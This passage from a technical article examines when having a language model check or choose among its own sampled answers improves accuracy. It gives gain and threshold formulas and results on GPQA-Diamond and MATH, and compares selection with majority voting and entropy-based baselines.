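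Added assumptions were also a warning sign in the step-by-step checks that Gupta and colleagues ran without Lean. Their system certified 54 science answers without extra assumptions, and 96% of these were right, compared with 78% of the 51 that needed one. The two groups contained different questions, so the assumptions may not have caused the errors, but users still have good reason to review the answers that needed an assumption first.

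### When choosing among answers does harm

A selector has little to gain when the samples nearly always agree or are all wrong. Hu calls the gain from a perfect selector the oracle gap. As with revision, the actual gain is what the selector repairs minus what it spoils, leaving aside questions on which it has no evidence to use:

gain = R × q − a × h

R, the oracle gap, is the share of questions where the first answer is wrong but another sample is right, and q is the fraction of those questions where the selector switches to a right answer. The first answer is right on a share a of questions, and h is the fraction of those where the selector switches to a wrong answer.

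On GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, Qwen3.6-35B wrote five answers to each question in each of three runs. The first answer was right in 283 of the 594 cases. All five answers were the same in 88% of cases, and the first answer was wrong and another right in only 18 cases (3.0%).

A selector from the same model family corrected 5 of those 18 wrong answers but replaced 15 of the 283 right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 47.6% to 46.0%. It replaced only 5.3% of the right answers, but there were nearly 16 times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. Even if it had corrected all 18, it would have gained only three answers overall.

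More varied samples might have widened the oracle gap. A model can also get past the limit of its first set of answers by writing new ones. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, had a model use its criticisms of the first set to write up to three more solutions, then choose again. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, this did better than choosing from the first set in nine, worse in three and equally well in four. The largest improvement was from 53.0% to 57.1%, for Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond. But the method used extra calls, which could instead have gone toward generating a larger first set.

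Sampling more answers and taking a majority vote is a strong alternative to verification. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared majority voting with a verifier trained for the task, using Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. The verifier needed eight times as much compute to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%.

Gupta and colleagues' step-by-step check answered 35% of GPQA questions and got 87.6% of those right. A plain vote of 30 samples, accepted only when every sample that gave an answer agreed, answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right, but used 1.57 times as many tokens. On the much easier MATH-500 problems, the step-by-step check raised accuracy by at most 4.8 points and left 13 to 27% of attempts without a certified answer.

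### Deciding whether to use a self-check

A developer should first estimate how much choosing among several sampled answers could improve accuracy. This takes a few hundred labelled questions like those the system will receive, with several sampled answers to each. If the first answer is rarely wrong when another is right, choosing among samples isn't worth the extra computation. The 198 GPQA questions were enough to show this. A check may still be useful for deciding when not to answer, because the system can withhold a wrong answer even if none of its samples is right.

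The next step is to measure how often the check accepts the model's own wrong answers and rejects its right ones. The test should use the model's real errors, since invented ones are often easier to catch. It should also use the same prompt as the final system, preferably in a new conversation. A checker from another model family is also worth testing on the same answers.

The developer should then compare the check with the answer likelihood, where available, and with a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens. Voting doesn't work for open-ended answers, which rarely match exactly. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) describes another baseline that takes little compute. The method uses the entropy −Σ p ln p to measure how evenly the model spread its probability over possible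 tokens near the end of each answer, then chooses the answer with the lowest typical value. On seven maths, science and coding tests, this did about as well as voting.

Finally, the developer should choose a threshold based on the cost of each mistake. As in the earlier rule for when to act, let c be the loss from acting on a wrong answer, with the gain from a right one set to 1. With base rate a, share of right answers accepted T and false acceptance rate F, using the check is better than acting on every answer if:

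c > a(1 − T) / ((1 − a)(1 − F))

Using it is better than never acting if:

c < aT / ((1 − a)F)

Gemma's check in Kumaran and colleagues' trivia test (a = 75.5%, T = 98%, F = 68%) is worth using if c is between about 0.2 and 4.4, ignoring the cost of running the check. If c is lower, errors do so little harm that the system should act on every answer. If c is higher, even the accepted answers are wrong too often to act on, and the system needs a stricter cut-off, a better checker or a person to review the answers.
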